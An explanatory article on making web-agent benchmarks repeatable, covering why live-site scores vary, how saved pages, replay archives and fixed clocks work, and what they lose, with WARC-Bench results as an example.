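# Controlled benchmarks for web agents: saved web pages, repeatable scoring, pop-ups and occlusion

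## Why the same web test can give different results

A web agent is an AI system that uses a browser to read web pages and act on them, for example by searching for flights, filtering product lists, filling in forms or looking things up. Researchers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. A typical task is to find a vegetarian lasagna recipe that uses zucchini and has a rating of at least four stars.

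Many benchmarks test agents on live websites, which comes closest to how people use agents. But owners edit their sites, prices change, and two people visiting in the same minute may see different things. A higher score can therefore mean that the agent is better or only that the sites were easier that day. To avoid this problem, some researchers save pages and test agents on the copies, while others record whole sites or build replacements that they host themselves. How much these methods help depends on where the variation comes from.

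### How a page reaches the screen, and how an agent uses it

When a browser opens an address, it first fetches HTML, a text file that describes the page in nested tags. It turns the HTML into the DOM (document object model), a tree in which every heading, button and text field is a node. Style sheets set the size and position of each node, and the browser paints the result. Scripts, small programs that arrive with the page, can then add, move or delete nodes and fetch more data, such as prices, reviews, an advertisement or a cookie banner. A page therefore has no obvious finishing point. Search results may appear half a second after the frame around them, and a chat window may appear ten seconds after that.

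The trees are large. Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Region4Web*, counted an average of 2,473 nodes per page in Mind2Web, a 2023 set of 2,350 tasks on saved pages from 137 real websites.

The agent observes the page, its model chooses an action, and the browser carries it out. This loop repeats until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps. The observation may be text from the DOM, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, which the browser generates for tools such as screen readers and which gives each element's role, name and value. Many agents combine these. The choice of observation affects the score. In *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the model Gemini-3-Pro solved 75.9% of 934 tasks with a screenshot and the DOM, and 59.2% with the DOM alone.

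Most single actions barely change a page. Kwon and Lee found that 52.9% of the steps that stayed on one page neither added nor removed a DOM element. But the agent chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones, so a small difference can grow. A banner at step two may lead the agent to click something different at step three and then open a page it would not otherwise have opened.

### What differs between two loads of one address

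Much of the evidence comes from two live benchmarks. WebVoyager, from 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) thought it was too narrow and too easy, and introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites, in *An Illusion of Progress?*. Their deliberately simple agent, which typed a query into Google and opened a result, solved 51% of a WebVoyager sample and 22% of an Online-Mind2Web sample.

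The most familiar change is in a site's content, such as stock, prices, rankings or news, and it can make a right answer wrong. *WebFovea* (2026) sorts 100 live tasks by their best outcome. In 13, the reference answer no longer matched the site or relied on a different definition, and in 16, the network used for the tests could not reach the site.

Results also depend on when a test runs. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) audited all 643 WebVoyager tasks and found more than 75 with fixed dates. An agent can't complete a hotel booking task, for example, once the date has passed. Moving the date forward fixes the task but may change its difficulty, because an agent often has to click through a calendar month by month. Other tasks involve finding shops that are "open now", so the answer depends on the hour and the time zone.

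A website can show different pages to visitors in different places. Akkil and colleagues note that ESPN may show or hide the NHL on its homepage depending on the visitor's location, that Amazon switches language, and that EU rules can put a consent banner in the way. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested one GPT-3.5 agent on 104 live tasks from three countries. Using Chrome on Windows, it completed 16.5% of them from a US address, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.65% from the United Kingdom. From the US, it completed 20.2% with Firefox and 15.4% on a Linux machine. These browser and system differences could be chance, since repeated runs of the basic US set-up had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The low UK result is less likely to be chance. Pan and colleagues do not explain it, but consent banners are one possible cause.

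Several other sources of variation are easy to overlook:

- **A/B tests.** A site shows different designs to randomly chosen visitors in order to compare them.
- **Login and cookies.** A returning visitor may have dismissed a banner that a fresh browser profile meets every time.
- **Advertisements.** The advertiser, and the size of the space the advertisement takes up, can change from one load to the next.
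- **Timing.** A slow response can leave the agent looking at a half-built page. Kara, Faisal and Nath, in *WAREX*, point out that instability can start in the network, on the user's machine or on the server, and that tests on stable networks leave it out.
- **Browser version and window size.** In a narrow window a menu may collapse into a small icon, so the agent needs an extra click.

Testing can itself trigger bot checks. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) found that checks became more common as one network address sent more requests. An agent can therefore face more checks than another simply because it was tested later from the same address. To limit this, they waited two minutes between runs on the same site on Online-Mind2Web. On WebVoyager, 93% of 86 attempts on Cambridge Dictionary ended with the agent reporting a bot check, compared with 2.4% or less on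 each of the other 14 sites.

### Variation that a frozen page does not remove

Even if an agent met an identical page each time, its results could vary, because a language model usually samples its output from a range of likely continuations. Pan and colleagues ran six models three times each and found standard deviations between 1.1 and 4.0 points in task success. Those runs used the live web, so the figures reflect both the models' randomness and changes in the pages, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

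The model behind a name may also change. While building the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice and keep the same access point. Resellers may also serve versions compressed to different degrees under the same name.

Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that turns pages into model input and model output into clicks. On the *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, GPT-5 scores 42.33% with one scaffold and 32.00% with another. Each entry comes from a single run, so readers can't tell how much of a small gap between scores is due to chance.

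The scoring method can also change the result. In WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, a language model looks at screenshots from each run and judges whether the agent succeeded. Xue and colleagues scored the same runs of OpenAI's agent Operator in several ways. Its success rate was 61.3% according to human reviewers, 71.8% according to a judge built on GPT-4o, and 58.3% when the same judging method used o4-mini. Even with GPT-4o set to its least random mode, repeating its judgments produced success rates that varied by an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

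### Three meanings of "the same test"

People who call a web test reproducible may mean any of three things. They may mean that an agent gets about the same score on a rerun, such as 60% one day and about 60% the next. They may mean that two agents face the same pages and scoring rules, so the difference between their scores reflects the agents. Or they may mean that the test stays the same over time, so a new agent's score can be compared with one from a year earlier.

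A test is repeatable, in the strict sense, if every run gives the same agent the same page and scores it the same way. Even then, an agent whose model is random can score 58% on one run and 62% on the next. That spread is useful because it reflects variation in the agent rather than changes to live websites.

| Source of variation | Same result on a rerun | Same conditions for two agents | Same test a year later |
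|---|---|---|---|
| Content, prices, stock | At risk within hours or days | At risk if the agents run at different times | Usually lost |
| Redesigned or closed sites | Rarely at risk | Rarely at risk | Lost |
| A/B tests, advertisements, load timing | At risk on every load | At risk by chance | At risk as designs and advertisers change |
| Location, cookies, browser, window | Safe if the settings stay fixed | At risk between laboratories | At risk if nobody recorded the settings |
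| Bot checks | At risk, more so with repeated runs | At risk, even from the order of testing | At risk as sites tighten them |
| Randomness in the model | At risk | Pages stay equal, but scores are noisy | Pages stay equal, but scores are noisy |
| Silent model updates | At risk | Pages stay equal, but the agent may not be the one named | The old agent may be gone |
| Scoring method | At risk by a point or so with the same judge | At risk if the judges differ | At risk when a judge model retires |

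The judge's retirement has already happened: Pham-Dinh and colleagues had to use GPT-4o for WebVoyager because the official judge model no longer exists.

Equal conditions are the easiest of the three to approach on the live web, at least within one study. *RMSWeb* (2026) describes running all models within the same time window, so that slow changes affect them alike. *FocusMem* (2026) filtered its tasks once, removing those that outside obstacles had blocked, and gave every method the same remaining set. OSU NLP, which runs the official Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, asks entrants to start each task at the specified website and to use one judge model.

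Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. Published WebVoyager scores are based on 643, 640, 635, 598, 588 or 536 tasks, depending on which tasks the evaluators judged impossible or unreachable. Pham-Dinh and colleagues report that the same agent scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the 536 they kept. On Online-Mind2Web, where they removed only 20 tasks, the score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%.

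Akkil and colleagues measured Operator at 68.6% on their revised WebVoyager, while OpenAI had reported 87%. Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones and required the agent to finish on the named site. OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks from its own run, so the gap can't be attributed to page variation alone.

The problem has grown as scores have risen. The company Browser Use lists 97% on Online-Mind2Web for its agent and 93% for GPT-5.4 on its own comparison page, and adds that OpenAI did not publish the judge, the test software or the task-level results behind the 93%. The benchmark has 300 tasks, so the gap is twelve tasks, which a handful of blocked sites or a different judge could explain.

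### How fast live tests decay

Two widely cited figures for the decay of Mind2Web measure different things. Later papers, including work by Yuan and colleagues, cite the lower figure, 12%, second-hand. It comes from Pan and colleagues, who drew 780 Mind2Web tasks about a year after the set's release and found that 96 had completely expired on the live sites. They had already excluded every task that mentioned a specific date or time, and those tasks are the most certain to expire, so 12% is probably too low for the whole set.

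The higher figure is from Xue and colleagues, who checked 650 randomly chosen tasks for their 2025 paper. They found that 47% were either invalid or had outdated reference steps, the recorded clicks that Mind2Web treats as correct. A person can sometimes still complete a task with outdated steps by another route. The two figures suggest that the recorded steps become outdated sooner than the goals do. They don't show that decay sped up, because they don't measure the same thing.

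Later benchmarks have aged similarly. The maintenance log of the *Online-Mind2Web* dataset lists 36 tasks replaced on 3 November 2025 because they had stopped working or their sites had begun to require CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs). It lists ten more updates between then and 2 January 2026. These changes affected about 15% of the benchmark in two months, though some of the faults had presumably built up unnoticed before November. Three of the six tasks updated in April 2025 needed another update in November.

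Mind2Web-Live, the benchmark that Pan and colleagues built from their sample, shows what a test loses when it saves web addresses but not pages. After removing the expired tasks and 142 unclear ones, they had 542 left. In each task they marked "key nodes", steps that every route to the goal must include. They usually check a key node by looking at the web address. For example, a search on the review site Yelp for places with free wi-fi must lead to an address containing the value "WiFi.free". Where the address does not change, they use a selector, a path through the DOM to one element, such as the link that adds all of a game's extras to the cart on Steam.

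Pan and colleagues preferred addresses because they survive redesigns better than selectors do. But if Yelp changed that value tomorrow, an agent that did everything right would fail and get the same score as an agent that got lost. Telling the two failures apart would require the page as it was. The recording tool saved a screenshot of each annotated step, but an agent can't click on a screenshot. Within three months, 7 of the tasks had expired and the recorded route had changed in 11 more. The team deleted or re-annotated these tasks, which kept the benchmark usable but changed it slightly. GPT-4 achieved the best result in the 2024 paper, 23.1%, on a set of pages that nobody can load again.

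Good records reduce this loss. *CAP* (2026), another live benchmark, advises printing the evaluation date beside every score. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises to archive each old version of its tasks and scoring scripts so that earlier results remain interpretable and reproducible. This seems enough to keep the results interpretable, but they remain reproducible only as long as the websites don't change. *TimeWarp* (2026) cites uncontrollable content updates as one reason live results can never be fully reproduced. The remaining option is to save the page itself, but *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) notes that freezing an environment "trades fidelity for reproducibility".

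## What a static snapshot keeps and loses

A static snapshot is a copy of a web page saved in one state, and it does not respond to actions as the original site did. A search button may still be visible, but pressing it brings up no results because the snapshot doesn't include the server that would find them. Snapshots come in several forms, which differ in what an agent can read and click and what an evaluator can measure.

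### Four ways to save a page

Raw HTML is the text that the server sends first. On a site that builds its content with scripts, this text may contain little more than an empty frame, so a program that saves it without running the scripts can miss content such as prices and reviews. *Archiving web sites* (anarc.at, 2018) explained that archivists could no longer rely on parsing HTML because browsers now ran arbitrary code. Raw HTML also links to images and style sheets by web address. If someone opens the saved file with a network connection, the browser fetches the current versions, which may differ from those in use when the page was saved. *Gwtar*, a proposal for a new archive format, classes a browser's ordinary single-file HTML save as not static.

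MHTML is a format that packs a page and its resources into one file, much as an email bundles its attachments. According to *Class CaptureSnapshotCommandSettings*, part of the manual for the browser-control tool Selenium, Chrome's MHTML includes external resources, iframes (pages displayed inside other pages) and shadow DOM (parts of the tree that a component keeps separate from the rest of the page). Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome and Edge are based, leaves out script blocks when it saves MHTML and disables text fields and buttons when it reopens the file, according to *mhtml in chromium* (2022). Chromium often can't display MHTML files that other tools made.

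The disabled fields are deliberate. *Disable form elements in MHTML*, a change to Chromium's code by jianli, explains that the browser opens these files in a sandbox where forms can't be submitted, and greys out the fields so that users can tell. The accessibility tree of the reopened file will probably mark the search box as disabled, so an agent that sensibly declines to type there would fail a step that was easy on the live page. A related change by jianli, *Remove attributes that contain javascript from MHTML*, strips out event handlers, the attributes that tell the browser what to run after a click. Software that uses those attributes to find clickable elements would miss those elements in the saved copy.

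SingleFile, a browser extension, saves a page as an ordinary HTML file with the images, fonts and styles embedded. By default it removes scripts, hidden elements and unused styles. According to SingleFile's *FAQ*, folding headings, maps and carousels stop working without their scripts. A closed menu is usually a hidden element, so its options may be missing from the file even though a visitor to the live page could have opened the menu.

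A DOM snapshot is a table of data about the page at one moment. Chromium has a command that returns the DOM, including iframes and shadow DOM, along with a rectangle for each element that takes up space. It also returns the style properties the researcher asks for, the text typed into fields and a flag for elements that respond to clicks. On request, it adds the order in which the browser painted the elements. Researchers can't open this table as a web page, but they can still look up a button's position and size years later.

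A screenshot preserves the page's exact appearance, including its fonts, but loses link destinations, element names and anything hidden. A click on a screenshot is only a pair of coordinates, which an evaluator can compare with a rectangle around the correct element.

| Form | What an agent can read | Can a browser display it again? | What a click does | What an evaluator can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
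| Raw HTML | The server's original text, often without content that scripts add | Yes, but images and styles may be missing or newer | Links lead to the live site, and other controls need their scripts | Positions, after displaying it again |
| MHTML | The page's content at capture, without scripts | Yes, most reliably in the browser that saved it | Little, because Chromium disables form controls | Positions, after displaying it again |
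| SingleFile | The page's content at capture, by default without scripts or hidden elements | Yes, in most browsers | Fields accept text, but controls that need scripts do nothing | Positions, after displaying it again |
| DOM snapshot | The tree, field values and chosen styles | No | Nothing | Positions, sizes and painting order at capture |
| Screenshot | Only what is visible | It is already a picture | Nothing | Positions in the original picture |

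The form also affects how hard the test is. *Beyond Pixels* (2025) compared forms on 52 pairs of a task and a saved page. In 42% of cases, the full DOM was too long for GPT-4o, which accepts 128,000 tokens (pieces of text). That share would be lower for a model that accepts longer inputs. The scoring also had to differ. For screenshots, the evaluators extended the rectangle by 10 pixels on each side, and for the DOM, they also accepted the element's parent. These allowances are reasonable but not equivalent, so a small gap between a screenshot agent and a DOM agent may come from the scoring.

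### How Mind2Web saved its pages

Each form loses something different, so it helps to save several. For each task in *MIND2WEB*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) saved four kinds of record: MHTML files, DOM snapshots with layout and style data, recordings of the network traffic, and traces of everything the person did. Their pages averaged 1,135 elements, compared with 28 in MiniWoB++, an earlier set of simplified pages. Kwon and Lee's higher count for the same dataset probably includes pieces of text, which are also DOM nodes.

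The collection had four stages:

1. The researchers chose three to five popular US websites in each of 31 categories, such as airlines or restaurants.
2. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk proposed tasks. They saw ten examples from ChatGPT for inspiration but were not allowed to copy them.
3. Workers demonstrated the tasks in a browser controlled by a recording tool.
4. The researchers checked every demonstration. They discarded 61 of 2,411 tasks, rewrote the descriptions of 390 and removed unnecessary steps from 187.

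During a demonstration, the worker first clicked an element. The tool highlighted the element but blocked the click. The worker then chose an operation, such as clicking or typing, and the tool carried it out. This ties each action to one element on the page as it was before the action.

Some actions, such as booking an appointment or posting a comment, would have affected real businesses. For these, workers chose "Click (Fake)", which the tool recorded as a click but did not carry out, so the dataset has no page showing what happened after the booking. The snapshots also follow only one person's route through each task, with an average of 7.3 actions. If an agent takes an equally good route through other pages, the dataset doesn't include those pages.

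The pages lost a little more when Deng and colleagues prepared them for language models by removing elements that were invisible or seemed to carry little meaning. This cut the average number of elements per page from 1,135 to 580. In the training data, the correct element survived 94.7% of the time. In the other 5.3% of cases, a model could not have chosen it, so scores on cleaned pages partly depend on the cleaning.

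### Capturing a page step by step

People demonstrated the Mind2Web tasks, but a program can capture single pages on its own. tamnd's *kage* describes a tool that opens each page in Chrome, waits for it to settle, saves the DOM, deletes the scripts, and stores the images, styles and fonts locally. A benchmark capture needs a few more steps so that other people can check it.

1. Fix the conditions. The researcher records the browser version, operating system, installed fonts, window size, language, time zone and location, and starts from a fresh browser profile. Anyone who reopens the file later needs the same window width.

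2. Load the page, and note the address and time. A site may return a bot check or an error message in place of the page, and an automated capture will save that just as readily. It helps to check for something that must be there, such as the product's name.

3. Wait by a stated rule. gildas, in *SingleFile*, tells users to wait until the page has fully loaded, which leaves the decision to each user. A benchmark needs a rule that a program can follow. A fixed delay of five seconds is simple but may be too short on a slow connection. Waiting until network traffic stops adapts to the connection, but some pages never stop fetching advertisements, so this rule also needs a time limit.

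4. Scroll through the page. Many sites load an image only when the visitor gets near it, so without scrolling, the lower part of a snapshot may be full of grey boxes. DW-dev, in *Save Page WE*, offers two methods: scrolling down, or shrinking the page so that more of it fits on the screen. Scrolling can change the page, for instance by adding posts to an endless feed, so the researcher should set a stopping point and return to the top before saving.

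5. Serialise the current DOM, which means writing the tree out as text. The original source is not enough, because it lacks whatever the scripts added. The simplest method, asking the browser for the page's HTML, also leaves out shadow DOM, the contents of iframes and text that someone has typed into a field. A canvas is another problem. This is an area where scripts draw a chart or a map, and the DOM contains only the empty element, so the capture program has to save the drawing as an image.

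A saved page can be missing the contents of its iframes even when the tool that saved it supports them. The bug report Mozilla's *[Fission] Frame contents are sometimes missing from saved pages with SingleFile* describes this fault in Firefox. Later changes to the browser fixed it, but by then the link for reproducing it no longer worked.

The researcher should take a full-page screenshot and a DOM snapshot at the same moment, without reloading, so that the two match. Seckler, in *[devtools] Add DOMSnapshot domain for dom+layout+style snapshots*, gives a similar reason for Chromium's single command, which collects the tree, layout and styles together to avoid inconsistencies between them.

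6. Embed the resources. Some websites deliver images only if the request says which page it came from. SingleFile leaves this information out by default for privacy, so the images are missing from the saved page. A missing font is harder to notice. The browser substitutes another one with slightly different letter widths, a line of text wraps, and everything below it moves down.

7. Remove or keep the scripts. A script that runs again when the file opens may ask the server for data, get no answer and replace good content with an error message. In a reply on Mozilla's *Reviews for SingleFile*, the extension's developer warns that keeping scripts can corrupt saved pages. Removing them makes the page more stable, but menus and tabs that depend on them stop working. The choice should be the same for every page, or the exceptions should be listed.

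8. Record a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. If two laboratories get the same code, they almost certainly have the same file.

9. Reopen the file offline and compare it with the original screenshot. Disconnecting the network exposes anything that the page still fetches from the live site. The program that opens the file also matters. In the forum thread *Interactive webpage saved with SingleFile works in Firefox, but not in Zotero*, a user had saved a page with its scripts, and its interactive parts worked in the browser but not in the viewer of Zotero, a reference manager.

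### A frozen file is not a frozen picture

Even a perfect capture can look different later, because the browser recalculates the layout each time it opens the file. Edmonds (2026) measured this in *AllSERP* using AdSERP, a dataset of 2,776 trials in which people used Google while researchers recorded their eye movements, cursor movements and clicks. The AdSERP team had saved the HTML and a full-page screenshot of each results page between December 2022 and March 2023, using Chrome 110 on Windows. In a 2026 browser, the layout of the saved HTML differed from the screenshots by a median of about 13 pixels, and by about 45 pixels at the bottom of the page.

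Edmonds lists missing files, browser versions, fonts and Google's layout experiments as causes, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. The error would be larger at the bottom if small differences in height add up down the page.

Whether this matters depends on what the researcher measures. Google results are typically 80 to 320 pixels tall, so a click in the middle of one would usually still land on it after a 13-pixel shift. But after a 45-pixel shift, a click on the centre of a button 40 pixels high would fall outside the button's old rectangle, even with the 10-pixel margin that *Beyond Pixels* allows, so the agent would fail despite clicking correctly on the page it saw.

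Edmonds avoided the drift by measuring all positions on the original screenshots and using the HTML only to identify the type of each result. The software found the edges of the results in the pixels and matched them, from top to bottom, with the types listed in the HTML. This matching can go wrong. Google's blocks of local businesses sat outside the main list in the HTML, so an earlier version skipped their labels and mislabeled every result below them. Correcting this and a similar error with side panels changed the sequence of labels in 42% of trials.

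Much of this work would have been unnecessary if AdSERP had saved the position of every element while the pages were live. It saved positions only for advertisements, which received about 16% of the clicks in the main column. A DOM snapshot adds little work at capture time, and the saved positions can't shift later, because no browser has to lay the page out again.

The scale of the coordinates needs recording too. AdSERP's cursor software measured positions on a document 1,403 pixels wide, while the screenshots were 1,280 pixels wide. After Edmonds converted between them, the share of trials whose final click landed on a labelled element rose from 91.5% to 95.7%. The number of clicks that seemed to have narrowly missed an element fell from 510 to 5, so most of the apparent misses came from the mismatch in scale.

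### What only the running service can show

None of these forms can save the properties of a page that appear only when the service responds. Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, which tested AI agents on finding barriers for disabled users. They used SingleFile copies of 24 pages from 11 scholarly platforms, captured in a window of 1280 by 720 pixels. Each of the 250 test items paired a page with one accessibility requirement. The answers came from professional audits of the live services. The auditors had reported a fault in 78 items, and the researchers assumed that the other 172 had none.

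A saved page is enough to check whether an image has a text description, a field has a label, or text stands out from its background. It also allows some interaction, so the agents could press keys and follow the focus, which marks the control that will receive the next keystroke. They found 67 of the 78 faults, while a model that received only a screenshot and the accessibility tree found 52. Of ten faults involving keyboard use, the agents found nine and the other model found none.

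A static snapshot can't show whether a login works, whether a session expires too soon, or where the focus goes after a filter loads new results, because these need a server, a timer or a change of state. Mishra and colleagues marked ten items, all of them reported faults, as depending on behaviour that the saved pages lacked. Those ten make up 13% of the faults in the set.

The agents got most of these ten items right, even though the researchers had marked them as impossible. The published success rates with and without the ten imply that the agents flagged seven and that the model without any interaction flagged five. Perhaps the researchers marked too many items as impossible, since a page's code can hint at how it behaves. But the scoring checks only whether an agent reports some fault under the right requirement, so an agent could also have earned credit for a different fault or a mistaken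 one. The same doubt applies to the keyboard results. One of the agents' tools treated a control that kept the focus as a possible trap, although a selected radio button can correctly keep it.

The copies were also made after the audits. The ACS Publications website had changed before the researchers saved it, so they dropped its four pages and 44 test items. Smaller changes on the other sites may have gone unnoticed. A snapshot keeps a page as it was on the day of capture, but it can't recover the version an earlier auditor saw.

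The saved pages gave repeatable results. Mishra and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 agents over the whole set twice, and 241 of the 250 verdicts were the same both times. The files did not change between runs, so the agents most likely caused the nine differences.

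## Recorded and rebuilt sites that still respond

A replay archive is a recording of a site's network responses, which a program serves back so that the page loads and its scripts run. Menus therefore open, and calendars move between months. A search may return results, but only if someone made the same search during the recording. Researchers who want to give agents more freedom host whole websites themselves, often with a working database.

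### How a replay archive works

A researcher records a site with a program that sees everything the browser and the site send each other. This can be the browser itself or a proxy, which passes messages between the two. For each exchange, the program saves the request, including the address and any data from the browser, and the response, which may be HTML, an image, a script or a list of prices. The usual file formats are HAR (HTTP Archive) and WARC (Web Archive). *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two hold largely the same information, though WARC leaves out duplicates.

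Chromium's *Web Page Replay*, a tool for testing Chrome's speed, works like this:

1. The researcher starts the tool in record mode and opens Chrome with a setting that redirects requests for every website to the tool, which runs on the same computer.
2. The tool fetches each response from the real site, passes it to Chrome and saves a copy.
3. Later, the researcher starts the tool in replay mode. Chrome sends its requests to the same place, but the tool now looks up each one in the archive and returns the stored response.

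Secure websites prove their identity with a certificate. The tool can't produce a site's real certificate, so the researcher also has to make Chrome accept the tool's own. A companion program lists the contents of an archive and can edit them, for example by removing everything that came from one advertising company. An edited archive is a new version of the test, so it needs a new checksum.

### When the server can't find the stored response

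Suppose a shop's page loads its prices with a script that adds the current time, in milliseconds, to the address so that the browser won't reuse an old copy. During the recording, the script requests `/prices?item=42&t=1780000000000`. During a replay a week later, it requests `/prices?item=42&t=1780604800000`. The archive contains the prices under the old address, so a server that requires an exact match returns an error. The price column stays empty, and an agent looking for the cheapest item fails. In the results, this looks like any other failure by the agent. Random numbers and session codes in addresses cause the same problem.

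One solution is to match requests to the recording less strictly. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) did this at Apple to build practice sites for training agents. An AI agent first browsed a site while software recorded the traffic. The software then replayed the session, listed the requests that had no match, and compared them with similar recorded requests to see which parts had changed. It produced rules for each site that ignore those parts, and made up responses for requests that don't affect the task, such as those to visitor-counting services. It then tested the rules with the network disconnected.

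This process produced about 15,600 recorded environments with tasks. Kar and colleagues kept only sessions in which the agent completed its task on the recorded site. That makes sense for training, but a benchmark built this way would contain only tasks that one agent had already solved. Loose matching can also fail without any visible error. For example, if a rule ignores the page number, the server may return page one of the results when the agent asked for page two.

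### Fixing the clock and the random numbers

The other solution is to make the page send exactly the same request each time. Web Page Replay includes a script called deterministic.js, which replaces the functions that a page's own scripts use to get the time and random numbers. It has to run during the recording as well as the replay, so that both produce the same addresses. The version in Chromium's code works as follows:

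- **Random numbers.** The first 25 requests for a random number all return 0.462. The next 25 return 0.562, and so on in steps of 0.1. After 0.962 comes 0.062.
- **Random bytes.** Scripts often build identifiers from random bytes, which now come from the same sequence. A script that draws 16 bytes as soon as the page opens gets the number 118 sixteen times.
- **Date and time.** The clock starts at a set time, usually the date of the recording. It moves forward by 50 milliseconds after every 25 uses of the date function.
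- **Time zone.** The page always appears to be eight hours behind Coordinated Universal Time, or seven for dates in the summer-time period of 2010.

In the shop example, the script now adds the same timestamp both times, and the server finds the prices. The fixed date also means that a date picker opens on the same month in every run and a hotel booking for "next Friday" never expires.

The clock moves only when scripts read it. If only a countdown reads it, once a second, the countdown takes more than eight minutes to drop by one second. A script that keeps checking the clock until five seconds have passed must do so about 2,500 times. This may matter more for an agent, which may spend several minutes on a page, than for a speed test that loads the page and stops.

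In *Addressing the Adverse Impacts of JavaScript on Web Archives*, Goel, Zhu and colleagues object to removing all such variation. They show a page that breaks when every visit has the same browser, operating system, time and random number. Their example sets the clock to 1970, a more extreme change than deterministic.js makes, but both could cause some of the same problems. For instance, a script that gives each item on a page a random identifier may give 25 items the same one.

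Goel and colleagues instead remove only some sources of variation. While recording, they save the browser's characteristics, such as its name, operating system and screen size, and reuse them when someone opens the archived page. For the time, random numbers and performance measurements, they check whether the value affects which files the page requests, and fix the value only if it does.

In a test on 3,000 pages from 300 sites, a tenth of the pages had more than 30% of their file requests fail with ordinary archiving. With selective removal, 95% of pages had no failed requests.

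Their goal was to make archived pages load properly for readers, but a benchmark also needs to show every agent the same page. A page might download ten products and then show them in a random order. All the requests would succeed, so the method would leave the order random, and two agents would see different pages. As a compromise, a random number generator with a fixed starting value gives varied numbers in the same order on every run, and should break fewer pages than 25 identical numbers in a row.

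### What else can change during a replay

The script doesn't control timers, so a chat window set to open after ten seconds still opens after ten seconds of real time. A fast agent may finish before the window appears, while a slower one has to deal with it.

Responses can also arrive in a different order on replay, which can undo the effect of the fixed clock. For example, if the price script was the 25th to use the date function during the recording, but an advertisement's script runs before it on replay, the price script becomes the 26th. Its timestamp is then 50 milliseconds later, so the address changes and the server again finds no match. Fixed numbers therefore work best with matching rules that ignore timestamps.

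A recorded page may also behave differently in a newer browser. Hantke and colleagues give the example of secure pages that include scripts from insecure addresses. Chromium ran these scripts before 2015 but has blocked them since, so a page recorded in 2010 may lose some functions in a modern browser. The simplest precaution is to store the browser with the archive, for example in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The container can also keep the language, fonts and window size constant. Scripts can also respond to the type of internet connection, the location, and the computer's processor and memory, according to Goel and colleagues.

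Hantke and colleagues measured how much replays differ from the original visits. They visited popular websites with a modified version of Chromium while two proxies recorded the same traffic, one as HAR and the other as WARC. On each page, they counted calls to two groups of browser functions, those that read and change styles and those that pass messages between parts of a page. They then replayed both archives and counted again. Every step worked on 8,150 sites.

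Hantke and colleagues compared the number of calls to each function on each replayed site with the number on the original. In both formats, the number was the same in 54% of cases and lower in about 42%. The average difference across sites was 13.9% for HAR and 13.3% for WARC. They think some functions were called more often because replayed responses arrive without network delay. They link some of the missing calls to bot checks and advertisements, which need a live server. One Google advertisement, for example, showed only a static logo when replayed.

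Replays also missed some of the content that scripts add to the DOM. On the live web, scripts added inline event handlers on 1,644 sites. These handlers appeared on 1,472 sites in the WARC replays and 1,368 in the HAR replays.

### Recording what the browser did

The modified browser, WebREC, avoids these differences by recording the page's activity during the original visit. It saves a Web Execution Bundle, which contains a screenshot, a HAR file and a graph linking each network request, DOM change and function call to its cause. In the same test, WebREC's counts differed from the original by an average of 0.7%.

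The 0.7% comes from measuring one visit in two ways, while the 13% comes from running the page a second time. Two live visits would also differ, so archiving may not have caused the whole gap. The test covered only two groups of functions, and the gap could be larger or smaller for others.

An agent can't click on a graph, so these bundles can't replace a replay archive as a test environment, but they could help explain a result. If an agent missed a button because a banner appeared, the graph could show which script added the banner. Replaying the network traffic might not show this, because the banner might not appear the second time.

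### WARC-Bench: testing agents on replayed sites

*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses replay archives to test agents on short tasks that a person can complete in 1 to 20 actions. Examples include choosing a date, moving a slider to 40, and showing only the open tickets in a customer support system. These tasks are small parts of longer jobs, and most depend on scripts, so a static snapshot would not be enough.

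The benchmark has 438 evaluation tasks. The main test set contains 200, all on real websites such as GitHub and Zendesk. The other 238 form a development set, which researchers can use while improving an agent; 60 are on real sites and 178 on sites that a language model generated. Another 1,059 generated tasks are for training. The benchmark uses 29 real sites and 62 generated ones.

Each task has a WARC file, a starting address, an instruction and code that checks the result. Every run starts with a fresh copy of the site, so one agent's clicks can't affect the next run. The code checks the final state of the page, the final address or the agent's answer. For a slider task, it might check that the slider's value is 4. The code doesn't check the steps the agent took, so an agent can use the keyboard or the mouse, or make a mistake and correct it.

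Srivastava and colleagues tested most models with a scaffold they built, the Subtask Vision Agent, which gives the model screenshots and eight types of action. They also tested some companies' own computer-use agents. Each figure below is the average of three runs.

| Model and scaffold | Model version | Generated sites, development | Real sites, development | Real sites, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
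| Claude Sonnet 4.0, Subtask Vision Agent | May 2025 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Subtask Vision Agent | February 2025 | 83.0% | 78.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B after extra training, Subtask Vision Agent | 2025 | 87.6% | 76.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5, Subtask Vision Agent | August 2025 | 72.7% | 61.7% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, Anthropic's computer-use agent | May 2025 | 79.9% | 76.1% | 47.2% |
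| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | March 2025 | 62.2% | 49.4% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, Subtask Vision Agent | November 2024 | 7.9% | 14.5% | 9.2% |

The best WARC-Bench score, 64.8%, covers only the 200 test tasks, out of 438 tasks in total. The project page and the 2026 conference slides by Srivastava and colleagues still list it as the highest. The model that achieved it was released in May 2025, so the score is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

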